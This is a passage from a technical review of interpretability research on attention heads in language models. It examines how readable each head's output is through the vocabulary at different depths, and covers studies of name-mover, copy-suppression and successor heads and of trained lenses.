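Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads. They accepted a pattern only if it appeared in at least 20 of the 30 lists. In addition, either the rule linking attended tokens to promoted tokens had to be clear, or the promoted tokens had to be closely related to one another. They agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases on whether a pattern was present, but they could see GPT-4o's description, which may have made agreement more likely.

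In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students couldn't see. These cases make up about 17% of all the heads in the sample. In only about 3% of heads, GPT-4o missed a pattern that the students saw. If the sample is typical, people would find a pattern in roughly half of the heads instead of 62%.

This correction could matter most in the early layers. If the false patterns are spread evenly across the model, they would account for most of the 20% in the least readable layers. The students also saw fewer patterns in lower layers and found those patterns harder to interpret.

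#### Fewer different tokens in later layers

Elhelo and Geva also measured how varied each head's output is. For every token in the vocabulary, they recorded which token the head promotes most when given that token as input, then counted the distinct results. The count can range from one, for a head that always writes the same token, to the size of the vocabulary, for a head that copies every token.

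The variety of tokens a head promoted generally shrank with depth and grew slightly in the final layers, while readability did the opposite. The two may be connected, because a head that promotes only a few hundred tokens is more likely to produce 30 similar lists. Some of the rise in readability may come from this narrowing rather than from heads following clearer rules.

### Comparing heads with the model's output

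MAPS works from the weights, whereas Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, read heads while the model was completing sentences. They ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts, such as "The capital of Norway is", and recorded the state at the position where the model gives its answer. For each head, they computed the top-k overlap with k = 50, which is the share of the head's top 50 tokens that also appeared in the top 50 of the attention layer's output, the whole layer's output and the model's final output.

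Katz and Belinkov found the overlap only after multiplying the head's vector by W_O. Before that step, a head's result is 64 numbers. They padded these with zeros to fit the unembedding matrix and found no overlap. This makes sense because the 64 numbers are weights for the columns of W_O and aren't coordinates in the residual stream.

After W_O, the average overlap was low in roughly the first four to six of the 24 layers, rose with depth, and dropped in the last layers. Chance overlap is about 0.1% for two random sets of 50 tokens and 0.2% for the lists of two random vectors.

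All 100 prompts were ones that GPT-2 medium completes correctly, which it does for only about 8% of the dataset. Katz and Belinkov repeated the measurement without this filter and got nearly identical curves, even though the model then mostly predicts words like "the". The profile therefore doesn't depend on the model recalling a fact. They also found the same behaviour in GPT-2 xl.

#### A few large heads carry the overlap

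Katz and Belinkov next ranked the heads in each layer by the length of their output vectors. Only the few heads with the longest outputs shared many tokens with the attention layer's output. They concluded that the layer works as a gate that selects which heads' meanings reach the residual stream.

Part of this result follows from the attention layer's output being the sum of its heads' outputs, so the longest vectors dominate it whatever they contain. If two vectors at right angles have lengths 3 and 1, their sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the longer one and 0.32 with the shorter one. Random vectors with these lengths would show the same contrast. The overlap with the final output is better evidence, because a single head makes up only a small part of the final state. That overlap also rose gradually with depth for the head with the longest output.

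From about the fourth layer on, a head's top tokens resembled those of the one to three source positions that contributed most to its output, and hardly resembled those of the other positions. The readable part of a head's output therefore tends to come from a few positions in the text.

One of their examples shows that readable heads may not individually match the prediction. On the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one attention layer raised the probability of "Tokyo" from below 1% to 25%, as read through the logit lens. One of the layer's two largest heads had "Yamato" as its top token and also promoted other Japanese concepts. The other head's top token was "cities". When the two heads' outputs were added together, the top token was "Tokyo".

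In another example, GPT-2 small completes "Buenos Aires is the capital of". Head 11 had the longest output in layer 8. It is apparently the same L8H11 that MAPS labels as a name copier and whose name copying varied so much between prompts. Here it attended mostly to "Aires", and its top token was "Argentina", which does not appear in the prompt.

Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that the overlap ignores synonyms. A head that wrote "automobile" when the model was about to output "car" would get no credit for it. They also acknowledge that they ran no interventions.

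### Reading the output space without any input

Yamagiwa and colleagues applied their subspace projection to GPT-2 small and listed the top ten tokens for the heads in their diagrams of related heads. The projection requires neither prompts nor a token-to-token table.

They found the lists for middle and late layers relatively easy to interpret, and those for early layers harder. The list for L8H5 was mostly punctuation such as "?" and "!", L9H4 had personal pronouns, and L10H6 had many words about politics. Heads that copy names in the Mary and John task mostly had nouns, and induction heads often had numbers. They judged readability by their own impression of the lists, without independent raters or a count for each layer.

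They also tried to confirm the labels in a running model by averaging the token probabilities that each head's output gives through the unembedding over a large collection of web text. The results weren't interpretable, probably because most text has nothing to do with any one head's topic. So it isn't clear that L10H6 makes political words more likely, even though its list suggests this.

### Newer models

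More recent work studies larger models, but much of it focuses on finding particular heads and doesn't report a readability rate for each layer. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) scored all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. They collected each head's outputs over many trivia questions and looked for a small set of unembedding vectors that could reconstruct those outputs.

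Their algorithm picks the token whose vector lines up best with the head's outputs across all questions. It fits that vector to the outputs, subtracts the result and searches the remainder for the next token. The subtraction stops the list from filling up with variants of one word. Ordinary logit lens lists for the same heads were noisier and more repetitive. But the algorithm ignores the sign when it picks a token, so the list can include tokens that the head suppresses.

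Basile and colleagues show four heads as examples, L18H27 (political terms), L24H20 (nationalities), L25H14 (months) and L30H28 (numbers). The model has 32 layers, so these heads lie at depths of 56% to 94%. That range fits the other scans, but the examples were chosen to illustrate specialised heads, and four heads are too few to establish a depth profile.

Basile and colleagues tested whether such heads matter. To find heads for countries, they allowed only country names in the reconstruction and ranked heads by how much of their variation this reconstruction explained. Reversing the outputs of the top eight heads clearly reduced accuracy on questions whose answer is a country, and reduced it less on other questions. Reversing random heads from the same layers had little effect, so depth alone can't explain the result. When they instead picked the heads that gave country tokens the highest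 average logits, accuracy fell equally on both kinds of question, so these heads were influential but not specialised in countries.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ranked the heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, by their estimated contribution to the answer for a set of images. It then listed the top ten tokens for the five leading heads. Most of these heads wrote words relevant to the answer, but some influential heads had no readable tokens, so a search that starts with readable heads would miss them.

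The newest general-purpose model in any of these whole-model scans is Llama-3.1, from July 2024, so the scans can't show whether more recent models have the same profile.

### What each scan counts as readable

| Method | Models | What the head receives | What counts as readable | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word relations | GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia, Llama-3.1 | One token's vector | The right target in the top k for 15% of pairs | Mostly middle and upper layers |
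| GPT-4o descriptions | GPT-2 xl, Pythia 6.9B | One token's vector | GPT-4o describes a pattern in 30 lists | 60–96% in middle and upper layers, 20–60% in early and last |
| Top-50 overlap | GPT-2 medium and xl | Real prompts | Tokens shared with the layer's or model's output | Low at first, then rising, with a drop at the end |
| Output space | GPT-2 small | Nothing | The researchers see a theme in ten tokens | Early heads harder to read |
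| Reconstruction from tokens | Mistral-7B | Real prompts | A few tokens reconstruct the output | Examples at 56–94%, no full profile |

The overlap with the final output measures agreement with the model's prediction, so a head can write readable tokens and still score zero. For example, the GPT-2 xl head that turns "Jedi" into "lightsaber" might write a clear list of science-fiction words on a prompt about Norway. A suppression head would also score badly. GPT-4o, by contrast, only had to recognise a pattern, which was not compared with a prediction.

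These methods measure different things, so their percentages can't be combined into one estimate of how many heads are readable. Their agreement on the early layers is more informative. Recognisable patterns and overlap with the prediction are both rare there, though either could have occurred without the other.

Average readability declines in the last layers, as measured by both the GPT-4o descriptions and the overlap measure. However, some of the clearest individual examples come from near the end, such as the numbers head in layer 30 of Mistral-7B.

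### What a low score in an early layer can mean

One possible explanation is that the test gives heads an input they never receive in practice. In five of the six models, Elhelo and Geva used a token's vector after the first MLP as the input to heads beyond the first layer. They used the raw embedding for first-layer heads and for every head in Llama-3.1 70B, because skipping the MLP gave better results in that model.

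These inputs are most realistic for the earliest heads. A first-layer head reads the embedding, apart from normalisation and any position information. A head in layer 40 of GPT-2 xl reads a residual stream to which 40 layers have added their outputs, and the test omits nearly all of those outputs. Late heads still score much better than early ones, which suggests that unrealistic inputs are not the main cause of low scores.

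Katz and Belinkov, who used the inputs that heads receive from real prompts, and Yamagiwa and colleagues, who used no input, also found early heads less readable than later ones. The choice of input therefore probably isn't the main reason for the difference.

A head can also score low because it does something that token pairs can't express. Elhelo and Geva give idioms and positional features as examples. A head that marks which word came just before the current one could matter a great deal without linking any particular word to another. Letting GPT-4o describe any pattern doesn't help here, because it was given only lists of token pairs.

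*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a head, L11H25, with both kinds of function. The paper breaks each head's weights into separate directions for reading and writing, then automatically generates a description of each direction without relying on the unembedding. Some of L11H25's directions concern Halloween, while others locate positions in the text. Someone who labelled this head from its most striking tokens would call it a Halloween head and miss its positional function.

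The remaining possibility is that an early head writes information about particular words in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes these projections as approximating what is "linearly decodable by the final layer". Later layers might still be able to use the information. The vocabulary scans can't rule this out because they all rely on the unembedding.

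The tokens in an early list also may not reflect anything about the model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applied the logit lens to the residual stream and found that tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate the top predictions in early layers. This is probably because such tokens make up nearly all of the vocabulary (98% if it has 50,000 tokens), so a random ranking would usually put them at the top too. Strange word fragments in an early head's list may therefore have nothing to do with what the head writes.

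*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) finds a similar pattern across depth using a measure that doesn't involve the vocabulary. It studies an unusual model with 144 heads, designed so that people can interpret its internal operations, and measures the share of each head's value channels that are both clear-cut and dependent on context. This share is near zero in the shallow layers, rises to 87–88% at layers 8 and 9, and falls somewhat at layer 11.

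The resemblance suggests that the unembedding may not be the only reason early heads look different. But in this model the MLP layers take over the shallow, local work, and attention in the early layers becomes constant. The model's early heads score low because they do little that depends on context, which needn't be true of early heads in an ordinary language model.

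## What do the later heads write, and why are the last layers harder to read?

The best-understood later heads raise or lower the logit of one particular token, usually one they attend to or one closely related to it. Most of the detailed studies date from 2022 to 2024 and cover GPT-2 small or the Pythia models. Later work has largely confirmed what these heads write but has changed some conclusions about their function.

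### Heads that copy names

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 similar sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56 logits, a gap that makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already occurred. At the final "to", other heads use this information to change the queries of three later heads, so that they attend less to "John". These three heads, called name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0), put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". The OV matrix of a name mover turns the state at "Mary" into a vector that points partly along u_Mary, which raises the logit of "Mary" at "to". The more a head attended to a name, the further its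 output pointed along that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81.

To check whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues ran the same weight-based copying test they had used on the suppression heads, but without reversing the sign of the OV matrix. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name was among the top five output tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

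In the intervention, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits without passing through any other head. The change could still pass through later MLPs, so the measured effect is slightly broader than a strictly direct effect. Replacing the output of any one name mover sharply reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John", while replacing that of either suppression head, L10H7 or L11H10, increased it. In this task, the name movers' tokens fit a preset relation, match the model's prediction and directly affect it, though backup heads partly take over when the name movers are removed.

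Two years later, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* confirmed the labels of all five heads from their weights alone. It also found 21 more name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, six of which Wang and colleagues had already identified as backups. When Elhelo and Geva forced the extra heads to attend to a name, the heads' outputs closely matched what the weights predicted. The five original heads also implement many other relations, so "name mover" describes what they do in one task and may not be their main function.

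### A head that suppresses copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) examines what L10H7 does in ordinary web text and describes its main role in three steps. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model first predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared. L10H7 then attends from "and" back to "love". Finally, it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

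The head's weights support the second step. McDougall and colleagues gave the head one token's unembedding vector as the current prediction and compared its attention scores for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token received the highest score. They acknowledge that this simplified input doesn't fully represent the head's behaviour.

The third step used the token-to-token table with the state after the first MLP as input. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In real text, the figure was 78.24% when the head attended strongly to a token. The weights therefore show fairly accurately what this head writes, even though it is in the second-to-last layer and reads states that ten earlier layers have changed.

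To find out how much of the head's behaviour these steps cover, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. At each source position, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the logit of the token at that position. They also kept only the 5% of source tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and replaced the rest with average values. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

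effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_kept is the average divergence from the model's normal predictions when only copy suppression remains. D_removed is the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect is replaced with its average. The result was 76.9%, compared with 81.1% when restricting only what the head writes and 95.2% when restricting only where it reads.

The 81.1% figure is unusually strong evidence that a head writes vocabulary tokens. L10H7 can write in 64 dimensions, but one direction per source position, fixed in advance by the token at that position, reproduces most of its direct effect on the predictions. The measure leaves out anything the head writes for later layers to use, but this omission is probably small because most of L10H7's effect on the model's prediction error came through the direct path.

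McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when L10H7 becomes active or how strongly it suppresses a token, and they don't know why models develop suppression heads. Wang and colleagues had speculated that these heads "hedge" against confident mistakes. The later result supports this, because L10H7 lowers the model's average error by reducing overconfident copying.

### Heads that continue a sequence

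Some heads write the next item in a sequence instead of the token they attend to. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports heads that map "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "first" to "second" in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. The models with these heads ranged from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

They tested each head on eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. A head passes for "Monday" if attending to it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. A head's successor score is the share of tokens for which it passes, and a head that scores above one half counts as a successor head. In Pythia-1.4B, the highest-scoring head was L12H0, halfway through the model's 24 layers.

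This test is easier to pass than one that requires "Tuesday" to be among the top tokens, because a head could rank "Tuesday" 5,000th in the vocabulary and still pass if the other six days ranked lower. Elhelo and Geva used a stricter test with calendar years. In Pythia 12B, the best head put the following year among its top ten tokens for all 147 years they tried. Removing 56 heads with high scores for this relation reduced accuracy at naming the next year from 0.92 to 0.00, whereas removing random heads reduced it only to 0.87.

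L12H0 writes tokens but seems to read directions that several tokens share. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few directions from a larger learned set, on the states of number tokens after the first MLP. One direction tended to be active for 3, 13, 23 and other numbers ending in 3. When they passed that direction alone through the head, its output raised the logits of numbers ending in 4.

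A linear classifier trained to identify the last digit of numbers also gave the correct position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 words and letters from other sequences. So "February", "second" and "2" share a component that means roughly "item two", and the head converts this into the next item in the same sequence. A readable output can therefore come from an input that is more abstract than any token.

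More recent work suggests that models find the right item in different ways. *Successor Heads* describes heads that attend to the current token. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for this behaviour in three models that continued short sequences correctly 76–81% of the time. The leading candidates in OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B put at least 78% of their attention on the current token. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate, L3H5, put 91% on the previous token and 7% on the current one. But the search used attention alone, so L3H5 may not write successors.

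### Memory against the prompt

When a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, some heads favour the learned answer and others favour the one in the prompt. Yu and colleagues called these memory heads and in-context heads in their 2023 study of capitals. In Pythia-1.4B, L15H7 is a memory head and L19H14 is an in-context head. The researchers reversed L15H7 to make the model follow the false statement in the prompt, but found it harder to make the model return to the true capital by rescaling a head.

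*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false answer on 96% of 10,000 such prompts. The heads that most favoured the false answer included all three name movers, so their copying isn't limited to names of people.

L10H7 and L11H10 favoured the true answer by attending to the false one, "Google", and lowering its logit. They lowered it by 1.13 and 1.05 on average, more than any other head in the model, and together supplied about 70% of all the direct contributions against it. Their contributions to the true answer's logit were below the average for their layers. Someone who looked only at the logit difference between the two answers would therefore mistake this suppression of a copied word for factual recall.

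Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to three heads (L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8) raised it from 30% to 50%. The heads therefore affect the answer, but these interventions don't show whether they distinguish false claims from true ones.

The heads suppress copying whether the copied statement is true or false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt and strengthening the heads, which should have done little harm if they suppressed only false claims. GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when the heads' attention was multiplied by five, and less than 70% when it was multiplied by ten. Pythia 6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and mostly wrote words like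 "the" or "also" when it missed the fact.

In 62% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject contained the correct answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". With attention multiplied by ten, the model gave the correct answer for 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. For 45% of the others, it gave neither the correct nor the false answer. Suppressing one copied word often just let the model copy another. The gap between prompts with and without the answer was much smaller in Pythia 6.9B, which seems to recall more of the facts itself.

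Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model knew, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000. After filtering out the rest, Dotsinski and colleagues still reproduced the main result, but the effect depended heavily on wording. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, the share of true answers rose from 5% to 50% before they changed any heads.

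The re-examination therefore kept the finding that L10H7 and L11H10 lower the logit of a copied token, but dropped the idea that they specialise in facts. Its results also cast doubt on naming heads from their token lists. Campregher and colleagues decomposed the OV matrices of heads in Pythia 6.9B into their main directions and read each direction through the unembedding. L20H18 gave clear lists of places and languages, which matched the questions it affected most. L21H7 mattered mainly when the answer was an organisation, but its tokens were about food, clothing and hobbies. L15H17, the head that most favoured the prompt's claim, gave little beyond grammatical words.

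If L15H17 copies whatever it attends to, it has no fixed topic, which would explain its result. A table pairing each attended token with the tokens the head promotes in response could reveal the copying, but a short list of the head's main directions could easily miss it. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, because reversing both the direction and the input that activates it leaves the matrix unchanged. The list for L20H18 therefore shows the head's topic but not that it suppresses those words.

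### How suppression affects readability

The GPT-4o descriptions and the overlap with the model's output both decline in the last layers. One possible reason is that late heads suppress tokens, so the tokens that show what these heads do are at the bottom of the ranking, which neither measure covers.

The top of the list would then look random. For example, suppose a head writes (−2, 0) to suppress "love", and four tokens have unembedding vectors of about equal length.

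| Token | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| love | (1, 0) | −2.0 |
| loved | (0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 |
| the | (0, 1) | 0.0 |
| an unrelated word fragment | (−0.2, 0.98) | 0.4 |

The fragment ranks first only because its vector points slightly away from the vector for "love". In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the top ten could all be tokens like this, while "love" and related tokens rank at the bottom.

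L10H7 and L11H10 are direct evidence that this happens in the last two layers of GPT-2 small. For 98.86% of the vocabulary, L10H7 puts the token it attends to in the lowest 5% of its ranking. Ortu and colleagues also found the effect in a whole layer. The model's last attention layer lowered the false answer relative to the true one by about 0.8 logits, even though most of the later attention layers raised it.

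It is much less certain that suppression explains most of the decline. Of the 250 GPT-2 xl heads that passed Elhelo and Geva's word-relation test, at most 36%, or about 90, suppress a relation on the test's list. GPT-2 xl has 25 heads per layer, so 90 heads would fill fewer than four of its 48 layers. Some of them probably also promote other relations, which would leave a readable pattern among the top tokens. Suppression would cause a large drop only if these heads clustered in the last layers, or if many more heads suppressed relations that aren't on the list.

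The suppression heads that researchers have located don't all sit near the end either.

| Heads | Model | Depth | What they do to the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | GPT-2 small | 75–83% | Raise the attended name |
| L10H7, L11H10 | GPT-2 small | 83–92% | Lower the attended token |
| L12H0 | Pythia-1.4B | 50% | Raises the next item in a sequence |
| L15H7 | Pythia-1.4B | 63% | Raises the remembered capital |
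| L19H14 | Pythia-1.4B | 79% | Raises the capital in the prompt |
| L17H28, L20H18, L21H8 | Pythia 6.9B | 53–66% | Lower the copied answer |

Pythia 6.9B is one of the two models in which GPT-4o found fewer patterns in the last layers. Its three best-known suppression heads are in the middle and upper layers, where GPT-4o found the most patterns. Ortu and colleagues chose these heads for a single task, so later layers may contain other suppression heads. But evidence from GPT-2 small alone isn't enough to conclude that suppression generally happens in the last layers.

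A simple test would be to give GPT-4o the lowest-scoring tokens as well as the highest. If suppression causes the decline, the number of readable heads should rise more in the last layers than elsewhere. Elhelo and Geva mention this as a possible extension of their method.

### Heads that write only occasionally

A late head may also write little that is relevant unless something in the text triggers it. McDougall and colleagues found, for example, that 5% of predictions accounted for half of L10H7's benefit to the model. The head made little difference in most of the remaining text, so a random sample of its outputs could easily miss what it does.

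An average over many prompts can hide this kind of head. In Pythia 6.9B, L24H5 favours the prompt's claim when the answer is a place but favours the true answer when it is a language. Campregher and colleagues found that its average contribution was only 0.03 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.78. Its tokens were easy to interpret and mostly related to English-speaking Commonwealth countries, but someone ranking heads by average contribution would probably ignore it.

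This could help explain why fewer of the late heads' tokens overlap with the model's output. Katz and Belinkov measured the overlap mostly on prompts for factual recall, which would leave many specialised heads with nothing relevant to write. Even a head with a very small output has a top 50 tokens, so an inactive head would count as much toward the average as an active one. They didn't test whether heads are inactive more often in the last layers.

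Rare triggers can't explain the drop in GPT-4o's descriptions, though. That method works from the weights and assumes the head attends fully to each token, so its results don't depend on how often the head activates in real text.

### Adjusting the whole prediction

The remaining idea is that late heads refine the prediction instead of adding a concept to it. They might correct the grammar, make common tokens more likely, or change the model's confidence. For heads in the last layers, this is mostly conjecture.

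Grammar is a weak explanation for why the last layers are harder to read, because grammatical heads can be readable. Of the 107 heads in which GPT-4o found a pattern, Elhelo and Geva classed 26% as linguistic, such as heads that complete a word fragment. A head that turned adjectives into comparatives would also have a clear token list. Grammar would make a head harder to read only if the head's changes were spread over too many tokens for a short list to show.

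A head that made frequent tokens more likely should promote much the same tokens whatever it attended to. Elhelo and Geva found that the variety of promoted tokens rose slightly in the final layers, whereas it should have fallen if many late heads did this. The measure is an average for each layer, so it can't rule out a few such heads.

Controlling confidence is a more plausible explanation. A head could do this through the final norm's scale, as GPT-2's entropy neurons do, and the head's top tokens would then be close to noise. But those neurons are in MLP layers, and none of the studies of individual heads described here tested whether late heads use this mechanism. L10H7 does affect confidence, but through the logit of a specific token, so its contribution is readable at the bottom of its token list.

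A result from Llama 3.1 8B may hint at a late adjustment. When Dotsinski and colleagues read the model's residual stream through the unembedding, about half of the final logits of both the true and the false answer appeared in the last layer. Raising both by a similar amount would do little to decide between them, but it could make the model more confident that one of the two comes next. If the logits of all other tokens rose by the same amount, it would have no effect. Dotsinski and colleagues didn't trace the jump to particular heads and had no explanation for it.

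## Why are early heads hard to read, and does a trained lens help?

Early heads may be hard to read because they write for later layers instead of for the output, because they use directions that the unembedding doesn't read, or because their outputs are too small to matter by the end of the model. The evidence is strongest for the second explanation, since neither of the others would make a token list unreadable on its own. If it is right, a learned translation might help. Several researchers have trained lenses to do this, but a trained lens can produce words that the head didn't write.

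### Writing for later layers

In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, a head can affect the prediction only by changing the logits directly. With a second attention layer, a first-layer head can also affect the prediction by changing what a second-layer head does. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads form this way in two-layer models.

Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, so the model should predict "Lovelace". An induction head at the second "Ada" has to attend to the position just after the first "Ada", but the embedding at that position only identifies "Lovelace". A previous-token head in the first layer attends from "Lovelace" to the position before it and writes at "Lovelace" that the previous token was "Ada". The induction head uses this information to attend to "Lovelace" and copy it.

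A three-dimensional model shows how this affects a token list. Let u_Ada = (1, 0, 0) and u_Lovelace = (0, 1, 0), so the unembedding doesn't read the third dimension. The previous-token head writes (0, 0, 1) at "Lovelace", which gives both tokens a score of zero. The induction head attends to the position with a 1 in the third dimension and writes (0, 1, 0) at the second "Ada", which gives "Lovelace" a score of 1. The prediction still depends on the previous-token head, because without it the induction head would have nothing to match.

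In this example, the first head changes the second head's keys, the vectors that determine which positions attract attention. It could also change the second head's queries or values. If it changes the values, the second head multiplies the first head's output o by its own OV matrix, W_OV′. Leaving out the attention weight and the norms, this route adds

u_t · W_OV′ o

to the logit of token t. An ordinary token list uses u_t · o and misses this contribution.

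In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found an example involving keys in a middle-layer head of Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 3.5. The head tends to link a place to something that doesn't belong with it. They tested it on 185 sentences that each assigned five cities to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the wrong city more than to any of the right ones.

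In ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" back to "Chikumbuso" and written features for Zambia at "a". The later head matched those features against "Ivory Coast". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

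A later head used the earlier head's output, but that output could still have been readable through the unembedding. The earlier head could have written along the unembedding vector for "Zambia", and the later head could have learned to read that direction. Luger and colleagues identified the content with a separate set of learned features, not with the unembedding, so the example doesn't show whether this happened. When later layers use a head's output, its token list is unreadable only if those layers read directions that the unembedding largely misses.

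### Directions the unembedding doesn't read

Early heads may write directions that match no vocabulary token, partly because early layers have to assemble words from fragments. A tokenizer might split "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". The model then needs a state that represents the whole word, but the vocabulary may have no token for it. In that case, no list of tokens can represent what an early head helped to build.

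Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for heads that could do this in the first layer of GPT-2. They split each attention score into parts that depend on the tokens, on their positions or on both. The part that depends only on the tokens is

e_i W_QK e_j / (σ_i σ_j)

Here e_i and e_j are the embeddings of the current and earlier tokens, W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, and the layer's input norm divides by the scales σ_i and σ_j. In head 4, "Liber" had the highest score for "tarian". In head 7, the top tokens for "Jackson" included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

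Head 7 scored a token that forms a word or name with the current token above one that doesn't about 88% of the time. Four of the layer's 12 heads did worse than chance. These scores show that some first-layer heads attend to the other pieces of a word, but they don't show what those heads write as a result.

Luger and colleagues describe an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that behaves the same way. It attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in "1776". It also attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model determine the current line's width. A single list of promoted tokens would describe this head poorly even if the unembedding could read everything it writes.

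#### Changes in direction with depth

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the residual stream changes gradually across layers. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed a covariance matrix, which records how much the stream varies in each direction. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, even after they removed two dimensions with unusually large values. The final layer often differed sharply from the layers before it. These differences could mean that layers re-encode old information or that they add new information in other directions.

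In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested the directions more directly in Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers. They compared each word's unembedding vector with the direction that most raises the word's score after passing through the later layers, averaged over many prompts. The average cosine between the two was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33. So for most of the model's depth, the direction that most raises a word's score differs from the word's unembedding vector.

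They then edited the residual stream while the model answered questions about capitals. At the position of a country such as France, they removed the part of the state that pointed toward that country and added twice as much pointing toward another country. At layer 20, this made the model answer with the new country's capital for 73% of pairs when they used the averaged directions, but for only 2% when they used the unembedding vectors. Random edits of the same size never worked. The later layers therefore get the country mostly from a direction that would not show up in a plain token list.

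The opposite was true for setting the answer itself at the last position. Pushing the state along a capital's unembedding vector made the model output that capital for at least 90% of items from layer 7 onward, while the averaged direction reached this rate only from layer 28. An early component can therefore write a token that survives the later layers and reaches the output. However, the pushes were as large as the state itself, and a single head would rarely write that much.

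#### The 84.15% figure

In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) study a three-layer model that works on vectors instead of words. It reads sequences of 40-number vectors, in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the last plus a constant, and predicts the next one. On average, 84.15% of what the first layer's OV circuits moved was outside the embedding space. This figure seems to measure the problem exactly, but it may not apply to language models.

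To get the figure, Bhargav and Gu took what the OV circuits wrote, removed the part inside the 40 dimensions that the embedding uses, and divided the remaining length by the original length. A random vector would typically give nearly the same figure, about √(88/128), or 83%, because 88 of the residual stream's 128 dimensions are outside the embedding space.

Bhargav and Gu also found that the first-layer heads' direct contributions pushed the model's output in the correct direction. The second-layer heads contributed almost nothing directly, and their indirect effects seemed unimportant too, since replacing their outputs with averages raised the model's error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The 84.15% figure is therefore poor evidence that early heads in language models write outside the unembedding's directions. Language models also have no exact equivalent of this figure, because their tens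 of thousands of token vectors usually leave no dimension completely unused.

### Size

In many models, the residual stream vector gets longer with depth, so an early head's output is a small part of the final state. Suppose an early head and a late head both write vectors with a cosine of 0.2 to u_t. If u_t has length 1 and the final norm divides by 10, an early output of length 2 adds 0.2 × 2 / 10 = 0.04 to the token's logit, while a late output of length 20 adds 0.4.

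But shortening a vector multiplies every token's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Small outputs can explain why early heads have small logit shares, but not why their top tokens form no pattern. They also can't explain why Elhelo and Geva's word-relation test and Katz and Belinkov's overlap measure, which both use only rankings, showed less signal in the early layers.

### Describing early heads without token lists

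Early heads are easier to describe by what triggers them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 small. They joined the heads' weighted averages r_1 to r_H end to end, before multiplication by W_O, and approximated the result as a sum of learned directions:

[r_1; r_2; …; r_H] ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b

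Each d_i is a feature's direction, f_i is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active at once, usually 20 or fewer on average. Because d_i has one slice for each head, the lengths of the slices show which heads write the feature. Head k's share is

h_i,k = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖

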